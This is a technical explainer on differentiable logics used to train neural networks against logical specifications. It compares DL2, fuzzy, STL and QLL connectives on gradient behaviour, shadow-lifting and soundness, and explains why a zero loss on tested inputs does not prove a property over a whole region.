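The network can also cause a stall, whichever connectives the specification uses. Suppose the specification is the single atom y ≥ 1 and the network computes y = θ² from one weight. Near θ = 0 the loss is 1 − θ², the same curve as before, so gradient descent stalls at θ = 0 even though the formula contains no "or". If the network instead computes y = max(θ, 0), a function many networks use inside their layers, the loss is 1 and the slope is 0 for every negative θ, so a small random change to θ doesn't help.

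### Products of two small losses

Gradient descent can stall when the loss for "A or B" is the product uv, where u and v are the losses of A and B. The slope of uv with respect to u is v, and its slope with respect to v is u, so both slopes are small when both parts are nearly true. If u and v are both 0.01, each slope is 0.01, whereas using the minimum of u and v as the loss would give one part a slope of 1.

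Suppose we could lower u and v directly, with a step size of 0.1. If they start equal, each step multiplies both by 0.9, and neither ever reaches zero. If they start at 0.10 and 0.09, the smaller one reaches zero after 15 steps. If we used the minimum instead of the product, it would reach zero in one step. This slowdown gets worse as the number of parts grows. In the controller rule, four atoms with a loss of 0.1 each have slopes of only 0.001.

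Fischer and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. This compensates for small gradients if the logical loss is the only loss. It helps much less once the prediction loss is added, because the logical loss's gradient is still small relative to the prediction loss's gradient.

A margin on both atoms also helps. While both atoms are false, each has a loss of at least ε, so both slopes are at least ε. The slopes can still vanish in the margin band, but only when at least one atom, and therefore the formula, is true.

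### The comparison with Probabilistic Soft Logic

Fischer and colleagues use a small example to argue that DL2's losses are easier to minimise than those of Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL), which Bach and colleagues combined with hinge losses. In the example, the formula is x = (1, 1), both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and the search starts at (0.2, 0.2).

DL2 gives the loss |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1|, which is 1.6 at the start. Its gradient is (−1, −1), so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches the target in eight steps. The expression printed for PSL is max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). Both its value and its gradient are zero at the start, so gradient descent can't leave the starting point.

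The paper calls this expression a loss, but it is a truth value, since it equals 1 at the target and 0 at the start. The corresponding loss, 1 minus that value, is also flat wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 1, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

The flat region grows quickly with the number of parts. With n parts, this kind of "and" has a non-zero truth value only if the parts' shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1. This condition holds for half of the square of possible truth values when there are two parts, but for only 1/n! of the n-dimensional cube when there are n. For the nine comparisons of the ranking rule, the fraction is 1/362,880. Even if each of the nine has a truth value of 0.88, their shortfalls add up to 1.08, so the gradient is zero.

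PSL can avoid the flatness in this example by treating the two requirements as separate rules instead of one formula. With x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1 as separate rules, the penalties of Bach and colleagues add up to (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂), which is DL2's loss inside the square.

Multiplying the truth values would also avoid the plateau. At (0.2, 0.2) the product is 0.04 and its gradient is (0.2, 0.2), which is small but usable. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Evans and Grefenstette, who compared standard fuzzy connectives and found that multiplication worked best with gradient descent.

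### Terms of different size

A sum can have a useful gradient and still be hard to minimise if one term is much steeper than another. Fischer and colleagues met this problem when searching for an input that is within distance r of an image and gives the correct class a logit of at most δ.

To see the difficulty, suppose we change every pixel by the same amount d, in whichever direction lowers the logit, and the logit is then 8 − 40d. Let r = 0.1 and δ = 5. Any d from 0.075 to 0.1 gives a counterexample, and the loss is

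max(d − 0.1, 0) + max(3 − 40d, 0).

At d = 0 the slope is −40. With a step size of 0.01, the first step goes to d = 0.4, four times the allowed distance. The logit term is now zero and the distance term has slope 1, so the search needs another 30 steps to return to 0.1. If it stops before then, the point it has found is useless for training, because the rule applies only to inputs inside the region.

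A step size of 0.002 would have worked at once, but the right size depends on how steep the logit is, which varies between images and changes during training. The return is even slower for real images, because the largest pixel change has a non-zero slope only with respect to the pixel that has changed most.

Projection avoids this slow return by replacing the distance term. For this region, projecting means clipping each pixel to within r of its original value. After the first step to 0.4, the program resets d to 0.1, which is already a counterexample. Fischer and colleagues use projection for any condition that confines the input to a convex set with a fast projection, such as a line segment or a ball. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Projection doesn't help when both competing terms depend on the network's output, because there is no simple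 set to project onto.

### Balancing the prediction and logical gradients

The prediction loss and the logical loss can also hold each other in place. Suppose a network has one weight θ, the prediction loss is θ²/2, and the specification is θ ≥ 1. For θ below 1, the total loss is

θ²/2 + λ(1 − θ).

The combined loss has slope θ − λ, so with λ = 0.3, training stops at θ = 0.3, where the logical loss is still 0.7. The two terms' nonzero gradients cancel at that point. With a fixed λ of 1 or more, training reaches θ = 1 and satisfies the specification.

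Flinkow and colleagues recompute λ so that the weighted logical gradient is always half as long as the prediction gradient. This counteracts the shrinking slopes of a product. If the prediction gradient has length 1 and the logical gradient has length 0.001, λ becomes 500. At a stationary point of the logical loss, however, the logical gradient is zero, so the rule would divide by zero, and no value of λ would give the logical term a direction.

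When the two gradients point in opposite directions, training with the same rule always follows the prediction gradient. In the example with one weight, the prediction gradient is θ and the weighted logical gradient is −θ/2. Training therefore moves θ towards 0, where the logical loss is 1, a worse result than with the fixed λ of 0.3. Setting α to 2 instead of 0.5 would reverse the outcome. This is an extreme case, since a network with many weights usually has some direction in which both losses fall. But it shows that equalising the lengths of the gradients doesn't determine which loss training reduces when the two conflict.

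Nor does λ correct an imbalance inside the specification, because it multiplies every part of the logical loss by the same number.

### Shadow-lifting

Under some definitions of "and", improving one part can leave the value of the whole unchanged. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. The paper is about robot control and uses values for which higher is better, so "and" is traditionally defined as the minimum. If two parts both have the value −1 and a robot improves one of them to −0.5, the minimum is still −1, so a learning algorithm gets no reward for the change. The same thing happens with losses when "and" is defined as the maximum.

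Shadow-lifting means that improving any one part improves the whole, but the formal definition requires this only at points where all parts have the same non-zero value. The slope with respect to each part must be positive at those points. DL2's sum meets the requirement because its slope with respect to each part's loss is always 1. The minimum fails because raising just one of several equal values leaves it unchanged.

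The narrow definition matters, because the "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed satisfies it but can still penalise an improvement. They proved that this is unavoidable for any "and" with all six of the properties they wanted, which include independence from the scale of the values. Suppose one part is stuck at −1 while the other improves. With the setting they used in their simulations, their formula gives:

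| Value of the other part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| −0.63 | −0.923 |
| 0 | −0.970 |
| 1 | −0.998 |

The whole has its best value when the second part is at about −0.63, so an optimiser that can't improve the first part will push the second back down to that level. The underlying tendency is for all parts to rise more or less together, which Varnai and Dimarogonas regard as arguably desirable.

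### Why no "and" has all three properties

The earlier proof showed that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave a different argument for the same result. They compare two lists of values, such as (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1).

If the operation is associative, we can group the first list as "(1 and 1) and 1.1", which reduces to "1 and 1.1" by idempotence. We can group the second list as "1 and (1.1 and 1.1)", which also reduces to "1 and 1.1", so both lists must have the same value. But a shadow-lifting operation should give the second list a higher value, because it is better in one part and no worse in the others.

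Their remark mentions only associativity and shadow-lifting as incompatible, but the argument also requires idempotence. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting, and it avoids the contradiction because it is not idempotent ("1 and 1" is 2).

They also show that if an "and" of M parts is smooth, idempotent and ignores the order of its parts, its slope with respect to each part is 1/M wherever all parts are equal. To a first approximation, "1 and 1 and 1.1" therefore has the value 1.033, "1 and 1.1 and 1.1" has the value 1.067, and "1 and 1.1" has the value 1.05, whereas associativity would make all three equal.

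Each later logic lacks at least one of the properties:

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL, as redesigned by Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | no | yes | yes |

The first four rows are fuzzy logics. All rows except the last come from *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024), which used the proof checker Coq to confirm that product, DL2 and STL are shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas had published only half of the proof for STL.

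Without associativity, the loss depends on where the brackets are placed, which makes no logical difference. By the same approximation, "1 and (1 and 1.1)" evaluates to 1.025, while "(1 and 1) and 1.1" evaluates to 1.05. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* also argues that this version of STL is unlikely to have a standard proof system.

QLL is nearly idempotent. It replaces the maximum of the losses with a smooth approximation that has an adjustable hardness p, and repeating a formula adds only (ln 2)/p to its loss, or about 0.14 when p = 5. At that hardness, parts with losses of 0.4 and 0.2 have slopes of about 0.73 and 0.27, compared with 1 and 0 for the maximum. Flinkow and colleagues prove that these slopes are never zero, but they can be negligible. If the two losses differ by 4, the smaller one has a slope of about 0.000000002, so it is effectively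 shadowed.

### Evidence that shadow-lifting helps

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their shadow-lifting "and" on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions. They ran the learning algorithm 25 times for each combination of "and" definition and level of guidance towards the best route, with three levels in all. In successful runs, their version satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance, the minimum led to a feasible solution in 84% of runs and their version in only 60%. That difference is six runs and may be chance, but it does not favour shadow-lifting. An older shadow-lifting definition did worse than both, at 48%. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that its discontinuities hindered the learning algorithm.

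Their algorithm also doesn't compute gradients. It samples settings around the current one and moves towards those that perform better, so the experiment provides little evidence about gradient descent. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the concern that shadowing can lead to sub-optimal controllers, again for learning from rewards.

Flinkow and colleagues did use gradient descent in their 2026 experiments. They report that fuzzy logics consistently did worse than the shadow-lifting logics DL2, STL and QLL, and conclude that this confirms the hypothesis. Their results leave room for doubt, because the product logic is also shadow-lifting but performed much like the other fuzzy logics. On both of their rules for photographs of dice, DL2 also did no better than the fuzzy logics once we allow for variation between training runs.

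Flinkow and colleagues caution that the range of values may explain part of the effect. DL2's loss is zero, and therefore flat, wherever a formula holds, while the STL and QLL losses keep falling as the formula holds by a wider margin. To isolate this difference, they trained networks on a rule with a single comparison, which requires the correct logit to stay above a threshold around each image. Since the rule contains no "and", shadow-lifting can't affect the result.

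STL and QLL still did much better than DL2. For handwritten digits, a search that used DL2's loss found no counterexamples in the networks trained with DL2. A search that used QLL's loss found counterexamples in those same networks near 37.3% of the test images, but found none in the networks trained with STL or QLL. DL2's loss is flat where the rule holds, so a search that tries to raise it from such a point can stall even if a violation lies nearby.

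Part of DL2's handicap comes from the search setup. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the negated rule, which is positive wherever the rule holds and so usually has a slope there. A fairer test of DL2 would use that search.

Flinkow and colleagues varied the hardness p of QLL's smooth "and", which gets closer to the plain maximum as p increases. This tests shadow-lifting only indirectly, because they didn't compare the smooth "and" with the maximum itself while keeping the signed range. For a rule that separates clothing from footwear, the share of regions in which a verifier confirmed the rule fell from 97.4% at p = 1 to 88.0% at p = 10. We would expect this drop if shadow-lifting helps, but at most settings the results varied by more than ten percentage points between training runs, and on one of the dice rules p = 2 did better than p = 1.

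## Do fuzzy and signed logics give the same guarantee?

A fuzzy logic gives every formula a truth value between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully true. One minus the truth value can serve as a loss, so the counterpart of DL2's zero loss is a truth value of exactly 1. In some fuzzy logics, a truth value of 1 proves that the formula holds, but in others a false formula can reach it. Signed logics require a different test because their losses can be negative, and zero is only the boundary between true and false.

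### The fuzzy connectives

Let a and b be the truth values of A and B. Ślusarz and colleagues compare four fuzzy logics:

| Logic | A and B | A or B | "Or" of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.5 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 |
| Yager, with q = 2 | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | min(√(a² + b²), 1) | 0.71 |

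Yager's logic has a parameter q. When q is not 2, q-th powers and roots replace the squares and square roots. At q = 1 the rules are Łukasiewicz's, and as q grows they approach Gödel's.

Some of these rules resemble DL2's when written as losses. If u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b, the product logic's loss for "or" is uv, as in DL2. The Łukasiewicz loss for "and" is DL2's sum, u + v, capped at 1. Gödel's logic uses the larger of u and v for "and" and the smaller for "or".

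Suppose that an atom has the value 1 only when it is true. "And" preserves soundness in all four logics, because its value is 1 only if a and b are both 1. "Or" preserves soundness in Gödel's logic, where its value is the larger of a and b, and so is 1 only if one of them is. The same holds in the product logic, because a + b − ab equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 only if a or b is 1. The induction for DL2 therefore also works for these two logics, so a truth value of 1 proves any formula that uses only atoms, "and" and "or".

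The induction fails for the Łukasiewicz "or". Two parts with the value 0.5 add up to 1, so the whole formula counts as fully true although both parts are false. The same happens with Yager's "or" at q = 2 when the parts have the values 0.8 and 0.6. A larger q makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Two equal parts reach full truth at about 0.71 each when q = 2, and at about 0.93 each when q = 10.

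To see this with actual comparisons, we need a fuzzy rule for atoms. Affeldt and colleagues give x ≤ y the value 1 when it is true. When it is false, they divide the overshoot x − y by the sum of the two terms and subtract the result from 1, with 0 as the lowest possible value. (For logits, which can be negative, the divisor has to be the size of the sum, |x + y|. Otherwise the false comparison 3 ≤ −5 would have a negative overshoot.)

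Suppose the controller rule uses ≥ instead of >, the forbidden command scores 7, and the four others score 1 each. Every comparison is then false by 6 and has the value 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the four values to get 1, which means fully true, even though the controller is about to issue the forbidden command. Gödel's logic gives 0.25, the product logic gives 0.68, and DL2 gives a loss of 6⁴ = 1,296.

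A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, since 1 is already the highest value. Training doesn't correct the mistake either. If the other commands score 2 each, the four values add up to 1.78 and the cap reduces this to 1. The gradient there is zero, so the logical loss no longer changes the network, even though the forbidden command still has the highest score.

The cap does have a logical purpose. Łukasiewicz negation gives "not A" the value 1 − a, so "A or not A" always has the value a + (1 − a) = 1. In Gödel's logic the value can be as low as 0.5. But the value of an "or" depends only on the values of its two parts. If "A or not A" is fully true when A is half true, then joining any two half-true parts with "or" must also give full truth. With this negation, a fuzzy logic that always makes "A or not A" fully true therefore can't be sound for graded atoms.

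### Negated comparisons

All four fuzzy logics in the 2023 paper give "not A" the value 1 − a, where a is the value of A. So "not A" is fully true only if a is 0, and a false comparison often has a value above 0.

Ślusarz and colleagues illustrate the problem in Gödel's logic with the true formula "not (5 ≤ 3)". They give 5 ≤ 3 the value 0.75, so its negation has the value 0.25. But the rule in their table subtracts tanh of the difference from 1, and since tanh 2 is about 0.96, it would give the comparison 0.04 and its negation 0.96. The ratio rule does give their numbers, because (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25, so the example probably came from a version of the logic that used that rule.

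The conclusion holds despite the slip, because 0.96 is also less than 1. Under the tanh rule, a negated ≤ never has truth value 1, because tanh is below 1 for every finite difference. Under the ratio rule, the negation of 5 ≤ 0 has truth value 1, but the negation of a false comparison between two positive numbers never does.

This incompleteness is worse than the kind a margin causes, which affects only strict comparisons that barely hold. The formula "not (5 ≤ 3)" has a loss of 0.75 even though 5 exceeds 3 by 2. The ratio rule also depends on the size of the numbers, so "not (1005 ≤ 1003)" has a loss of about 0.999 for the same gap.

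DL2's method of pushing "not" down to the atoms removes the problem. It turns "not (5 ≤ 3)" into 5 > 3, which Ślusarz and colleagues treat as "5 ≥ 3 and 5 ≠ 3". Both parts have the value 1, so the conjunction does too. With this rewriting, Gödel's logic and the product logic are exact, but they have a jump at equality like the one in DL2's published rule. No continuous rule could be exact, for the same reason as before.

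### The competing verdicts

Ślusarz and colleagues list two of the four fuzzy logics in their table as sound (Gödel and product) and two as unsound (Łukasiewicz and Yager), although their section headings describe most fuzzy logics as sound but incomplete. The headings also describe DL2 as sound and STL as neither sound nor complete.

To handle negation, the soundness proof for Gödel's logic must show both that a formula with the value 1 is provable and that a formula with the value 0 is refutable. If "not A" has the value 1, then A has the value 0, so A is refutable and "not A" is provable. The proof supports no conclusion about formulas with values strictly between 0 and 1.

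They attribute the failure of Łukasiewicz logic to its rule for implication, which gives "if A, then B" the value min(1 − a + b, 1), where a and b are the values of A and B. This is 1 whenever a ≤ b, even if neither a nor b is 0 or 1, and then the induction hypothesis doesn't apply to A or B. We can use the ratio rule to construct a counterexample. In "if not (5 ≤ 3), then 5 ≤ 3", the condition is true and has the value 0.25, while the conclusion is false and has the value 0.75. The implication is therefore false, but its value is 1.

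Affeldt and colleagues then checked the soundness results with Coq. They defined soundness using ordinary truth instead of provability, so a logic is sound if a formula with the value for "true" is true and a formula with the value for "false" is false. Their results for the four fuzzy logics match the 2023 table. They also proved that DL2 without negation is sound. Their result for STL differs from the 2023 paper's because they let different values count as true.

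The proof checker also exposed mistakes in the group's earlier pen-and-paper work. They had tried to prove Yager's logic sound by analogy with the others, overlooking that it generalises Łukasiewicz logic, which was known to be unsound. They had also scaled comparisons to the range from 0 to 1 without proving that the results stay in that range, because it seemed obvious. For example, applying the ratio rule to 3 ≤ −5 without the lower limit of 0 gives 1 − 8/2 = −3, and the negation then has the value 4, which is also out of range.

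*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* repeats the account of the scaling errors, but its printed table contains another error. The table gives x ≤ y the value 1 whenever x = −y, which makes 3 ≤ −3 fully true. The 2024 table uses the comparison's ordinary truth value in that case.

### What the 2026 comparison measures

The 2026 paper's table of properties has a column for whether each logic has a sound Gentzen calculus. A calculus is sound when everything it proves holds in the logic's numerical interpretation. The guarantee that a zero loss gives goes in the opposite direction, because an engineer with a trained network starts from a number and wants to know whether the formula is true.

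Łukasiewicz logic has a sound calculus but, according to the paper's text, is not adequate relative to Boolean logic. DL2 is adequate and also has a sound calculus, which is new in this paper. The table lists Yager's logic as "unknown" and has no column for adequacy.

Each fuzzy logic also now has two versions of "and" and "or". One pair is always the minimum and maximum, and the other is specific to the logic, such as the capped sum for "or" in Łukasiewicz logic. Translating "or" as the maximum avoids the error with half-true parts, even in Łukasiewicz logic. A verdict on Łukasiewicz logic is therefore of little use unless we know which "or" the translation uses.

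Negation in Gödel's logic and the product logic is also different. "Not A" now has the value 1 if A has the value 0, and otherwise it has the value 0. For the false comparison 5 ≤ 3, with the value 0.75, the two rules give:

| Rule for "not A" | not (5 ≤ 3) | not not (5 ≤ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − a | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new rule gives a true formula the value 0 and a false one the value 1. It is standard for these logics and suits their algebra, but with graded comparisons it loses the soundness that the 2024 proofs established for 1 − a. Rewriting the formula to remove every "not" avoids this error too.

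### Passing zero instead of reaching it

In a signed logic, the loss for both x ≤ y and x < y is x − y, without the hinge, so it keeps falling after the comparison becomes true. A loss of −0.3 means the comparison holds by 0.3. A loss of exactly 0 means x = y, so x ≤ y is true and x < y is false. To satisfy a strict comparison, training therefore has to bring the loss below zero.

This means a single strict comparison no longer needs a margin. The earlier impossibility argument doesn't apply because the test is now whether the loss is below zero rather than equal to zero.

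With formulas that mix strict and non-strict comparisons, the obstacle returns. If "and" is the maximum, the formula "x > 0 and x ≤ 1" has the loss

max(−x, x − 1).

This loss is zero at x = 0, where the formula is false, and at x = 1, where it is true. No other continuous loss would separate true from false with a single cut-off either, because the set of solutions, 0 < x ≤ 1, is neither open nor closed.

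We can still get a reliable test by leaving zero undecided. If "and" is the maximum, "or" is the minimum and "not" reverses the sign, a loss below zero proves the formula and a loss above zero refutes it. This clearly holds for atoms, and each connective preserves it. A maximum is below zero only if all its parts are, and above zero only if at least one part is. A minimum is below zero only if at least one part is, and above zero only if all its parts are. Reversing the sign swaps proof and refutation. When the loss is exactly zero, a program has to evaluate the formula directly.

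Equalities can never pass this test, because the loss for x = y is |x − y|, which is never below zero. The engineer has to allow a tolerance instead.

A signed loss also lets the engineer choose the margin after training. If a formula without equalities has a loss of −0.1, enough of its comparisons hold by at least 0.1 to make it true. In DL2, a loss of zero shows only that enough comparisons hold by the ε the engineer chose before training.

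### Which values of STL count as true

STL uses the opposite sign, so higher values are truer. The comparison x ≤ y has the value y − x, and x = y has the value −|x − y|. The soundness of the translation depends on which values count as true, and the papers have tried three answers:

| Values that count as true | 3 ≤ 5 (value 2) | 3 = 3 (value 0) | not (3 = 3) (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ only | no | no | no |
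| 0 and above | yes | yes | yes |
| Above 0 only | yes | no | no |

Ślusarz and colleagues tried the first, because a definition that covers all their logics needs a single value for "true". Every comparison between real numbers has a finite value, so a soundness theorem would hold but wouldn't apply to any comparison. They considered giving every comparison the value +∞ or −∞, but this would make the loss discontinuous.

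Affeldt and colleagues chose to count zero and above as true. The last entry in that row is then wrong, because it counts "not (3 = 3)" as true when it is false. They therefore removed negation from the language and proved the rest sound, which they describe as the first soundness proof for any fragment of STL.

The 2026 paper counts only positive values as true and only negative values as false. This is the test described above that leaves zero undecided, with the sign reversed. It is sound even with negation, but it never counts an equality as true.

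For this test, the rule for "and" has to preserve the sign of the verdict. The rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed does so. Let m be the smallest of the values a₁, …, aₙ, let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m, and let ν be a positive constant. The value of the whole is

- m · Σ e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if m is negative,
- Σ aᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if m is positive,
- 0 if m is zero.

Every exponential is positive, so the first expression is negative. The second is a weighted average of positive numbers, so it is positive. For any ν, the value of the "and" therefore has the same sign as its worst part, as it does with the minimum. If two parts both hold by 0.1, the result is exactly 0.1. "Or" follows from "and" by negation and preserves the verdict too.

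### Quantitative linear logic

Flinkow and colleagues also use the whole number line, with lower values truer, but they choose connectives that machine learning already uses for other purposes. With a and b now standing for signed losses,

L(A and B) = (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

L(A or B) = −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

The hardness p is a positive number. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum. "Not A" has the loss −a. "A implies B" has the loss b − a, and comparisons between two outputs use the same formula.

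Theorem 3.7 of their paper states that a formula is true if and only if its loss at infinite hardness is at most zero. The theorem resembles DL2's but uses its own definition of truth, under which "not A" is true whenever the loss of A is at least zero. When that loss is exactly zero, both A and "not A" are true. For the ranking rule, this happens when z₁ = z₂. The formula "z₁ ≥ z₂ and not (z₁ ≥ z₂)" then has a loss of zero and counts as true, although it is a contradiction. An engineer who wants the ordinary meaning of "not" should require a loss below zero.

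Implication can differ from ordinary logic even when none of the losses is zero. "If A, then B" is defined as true when the loss of B is no higher than the loss of A. If A has a loss of −2 and B has a loss of −1, both are true, so the implication is true in ordinary logic. Its loss, however, is −1 − (−2) = 1, which counts as false. This error is on the safe side, because if A is true and the implication's loss is at most zero, then B's loss is also at most zero and B is true.

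At the finite p used in training, neither this theorem nor the adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues gives a yes-or-no verdict.

### How far the soft connectives can be wrong

Suppose that an "or" has two parts, and both fail by 0.1. At p = 2 its loss is

−(1/2) · ln(2e^(−0.2)) = 0.1 − (ln 2)/2 ≈ −0.25.

A loss of −0.25 looks comfortably true, but both parts are false. The opposite error occurs with "and". If two parts both hold by 0.1, the loss is −0.1 + (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.25, so a true formula looks false. The errors shrink as p grows:

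| Formula | p = 2 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" of 0.1 and 0.1 (false) | −0.25 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| "And" of −0.1 and −0.1 (true) | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.1 |

At p = 5, the hardness behind the QLL results in the main table of Flinkow and colleagues, both signs are still wrong.

For an "and" with n parts, we can bound the error. Let M be the largest of their losses. The sum of the exponentials contains e^(pM), and none of its n terms is larger, so

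e^(pM) ≤ e^(pa₁) + … + e^(paₙ) ≤ n · e^(pM).

Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

M ≤ soft "and" ≤ M + ln(n)/p.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a soft "or" lies between m − ln(n)/p and m, where m is the smallest loss. The error is largest when all parts have the same loss, as in the table.

The soft "and" is therefore never lower than the maximum, and it can only cause false alarms. For a formula that joins atoms with "and" alone, a soft loss of zero or less still proves that every part has a loss of zero or less. The soft "or" can cause false assurance, and to rule it out we have to lower the cut-off:

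**A soft "or" of n atoms proves the formula if its loss is at most −ln(n)/p.**

We derived this ourselves, and it proves that at least one atom has a loss of zero or less. For strict atoms, the soft loss must be strictly below the cut-off. For two atoms at p = 2, the cut-off is −0.35, so the misleading value of −0.25 no longer passes. For the controller rule, with four atoms and p = 5, the cut-off is −0.28.

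In larger formulas the errors of nested connectives add up, but "or" lowers the loss and "and" raises it. For photographs of dice, Flinkow and colleagues use a rule that the network must predict exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces. Each of the three pairs gives two conditions ("at least one" and "not both"), and each condition is an "or" of two parts. "And" joins the six conditions. At p = 5, the "or" can lower the loss by at most (ln 2)/5 ≈ 0.14, and the "and" can raise it by at most (ln 6)/5 ≈ 0.36. So a soft loss of −0.14 or less proves the rule, and one above 0.36 refutes it. A soft loss between these values is inconclusive.

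Subtracting ln(n)/p from every soft "and" cancels the error when all the parts are equal, but it can also make the loss negative, as if the specification held, when one part fails. With this correction, two parts at −0.1 give −0.1. But if one part fails by 0.1 and the other holds by 1, the corrected loss at p = 2 is about −0.19.

A very large p also reduces the error, but it sacrifices the smooth gradients that were the reason for using soft connectives. The error for two parts falls below 0.01 only when p is about 70. At that value, if one part's loss is 0.1 higher than the other's, the part with the lower loss gets less than a thousandth of the gradient through the "and". It is simpler to train with a moderate p and then check the formula directly at each input, as with DL2.

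### Soundness and training results

Training with a sound logic doesn't necessarily give better results. For the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest logit within radius 0.2, a verifier confirmed no regions for networks trained with any of the four fuzzy logics, sound or unsound. On the dice rule, it confirmed 2.9% to 5.9% of regions, depending on the logic. The unsound Łukasiewicz logic had the highest figure, but the differences are well within the variation between training runs.

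Unlike QLL's "and" at p = 5, STL's always preserves the verdict. Nevertheless, the verifier confirmed the digit rule in 46.0% of regions for QLL, 10.4% for DL2 and none for STL. The QLL figure varied by about 23 percentage points between runs.

QLL's false alarms may even help here. The digit rule joins nine comparisons with "and", so if the other nine logits are equal, the loss falls below zero only once the correct logit exceeds them by (ln 9)/5 ≈ 0.44, which works like a margin. But QLL's loss also keeps falling after the rule holds, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this from that of the margin.

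## Does a zero loss on the tested inputs show that the property holds on all inputs?

No, with a sound logic, a zero loss at one input proves the formula only at that input. A rule that begins "for every x in this region" depends on the largest loss in the region. If losses are never negative and the largest is zero, the loss is zero at every input in the region, so the formula is true at all of them. But training only searches for the largest loss, and the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, while a proof requires an upper bound.

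A search can therefore refute such a rule but can't prove it. Flinkow and colleagues likewise warn in their 2023 comparison that training with a logical loss, unlike verification, doesn't formally guarantee that a property holds in all cases.

### A violation between the tested inputs

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, a single adjustable weight θ = 0.5, and the output

y = θ − max(1 − 10 · |x − 0.7|, 0).

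The rule requires y ≥ 0 for every x in the region. The output is 0.5 almost everywhere, but it is negative between x = 0.65 and x = 0.75 and dips to −0.5 at x = 0.7. If we test the eleven inputs −1, −0.8, −0.6, ..., 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is zero at each, but the loss is 0.5 at the untested input x = 0.7.

Random inputs do a little better here because the violations fill 5% of the region, but eleven random inputs still miss them all 57% of the time. If 1,000 random inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the rule fails on less than 0.3% of the region. But the rule must hold on the whole region, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Testing a grid is infeasible for images, since even two values per pixel give about 10^236 combinations for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

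DL2 handles "for every" with a search outside its logical language. To include it in the language, Ślusarz and colleagues defined the value of a quantified formula through its value at the worst input. Their printed definition doesn't quite work. It integrates the formula's value times the probability density over a ball around the worst input, then shrinks the ball to a point. For any variable with a density, the integral also shrinks to zero, whatever the formula, and zero means "true" in their version of DL2. Dividing by the probability of the ball would give the intended value. They also describe the input that PGD finds as the global minimum within the region, but PGD isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

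Another approach replaces "for every x" with an "and" over the inputs in the current training batch. Flinkow and colleagues note that this loses soundness too.

### DL2's training algorithm

When a formula φ should hold for every z in a region, Fischer and colleagues describe training as a game between an optimiser, which proposes weights, and an adversary, which looks for a z in the region that violates φ under those weights. Their algorithm works as follows.

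1. Negate φ. Take out any conditions that confine z to a convex set with a fast projection, and call that set B. Call the rest of the negated formula ψ.
2. Draw a batch of training inputs x.
3. For each x, hold the weights fixed and use PGD to look for a z in B with the lowest possible loss for ψ. Call the result z*.
4. Hold z* fixed and take a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss of φ at z*, together with the prediction loss.
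5. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

For the robustness rule, B contains the images within r of x, and ψ is the condition that the correct logit is at most δ. If a rule has no quantified variable, the program skips step 3 and computes the loss directly.

In step 4, the logical gradient can be too small if the region is written as the condition of an implication. DL2 translates "if z is within r of x, then B" as a product of two losses, that of "z is more than r from x" and that of B. For r = 0.3 and a counterexample at distance 0.29, the first loss is 0.01, so the logical gradient is a hundred times smaller than it would be from B alone. Fischer and colleagues avoid this in their robustness experiments by putting the region in the quantifier, as in "for every z in the ball", so that φ concerns only the output.

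In the one-weight network, the loop can fix the violation it finds and still miss another. Suppose the search always starts at x = 0.62 and takes one step of size 0.01 down the slope. The output there has slope −10, so the search moves to 0.72, where y = −0.3. The loss of φ is 0.3, and a gradient step of size 0.1 on the weight raises θ from 0.5 to 0.6. After two more rounds, θ is 0.8 and the output at 0.72 is exactly 0, so the loss at the input found is zero. The output at 0.7 is still −0.2. The zero loss doesn't reveal this violation, though a search with more steps or different starting points would probably find it.

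The search also slows training. Fischer and colleagues put the slowdown for quantified rules at roughly a factor of ten. That matches their robustness rule on CIFAR-10, where an epoch (one pass through the training data) went from 41 to 419 seconds. But on handwritten digits, the same rule increased the time per epoch from 14 to 866 seconds, a factor of about 60.

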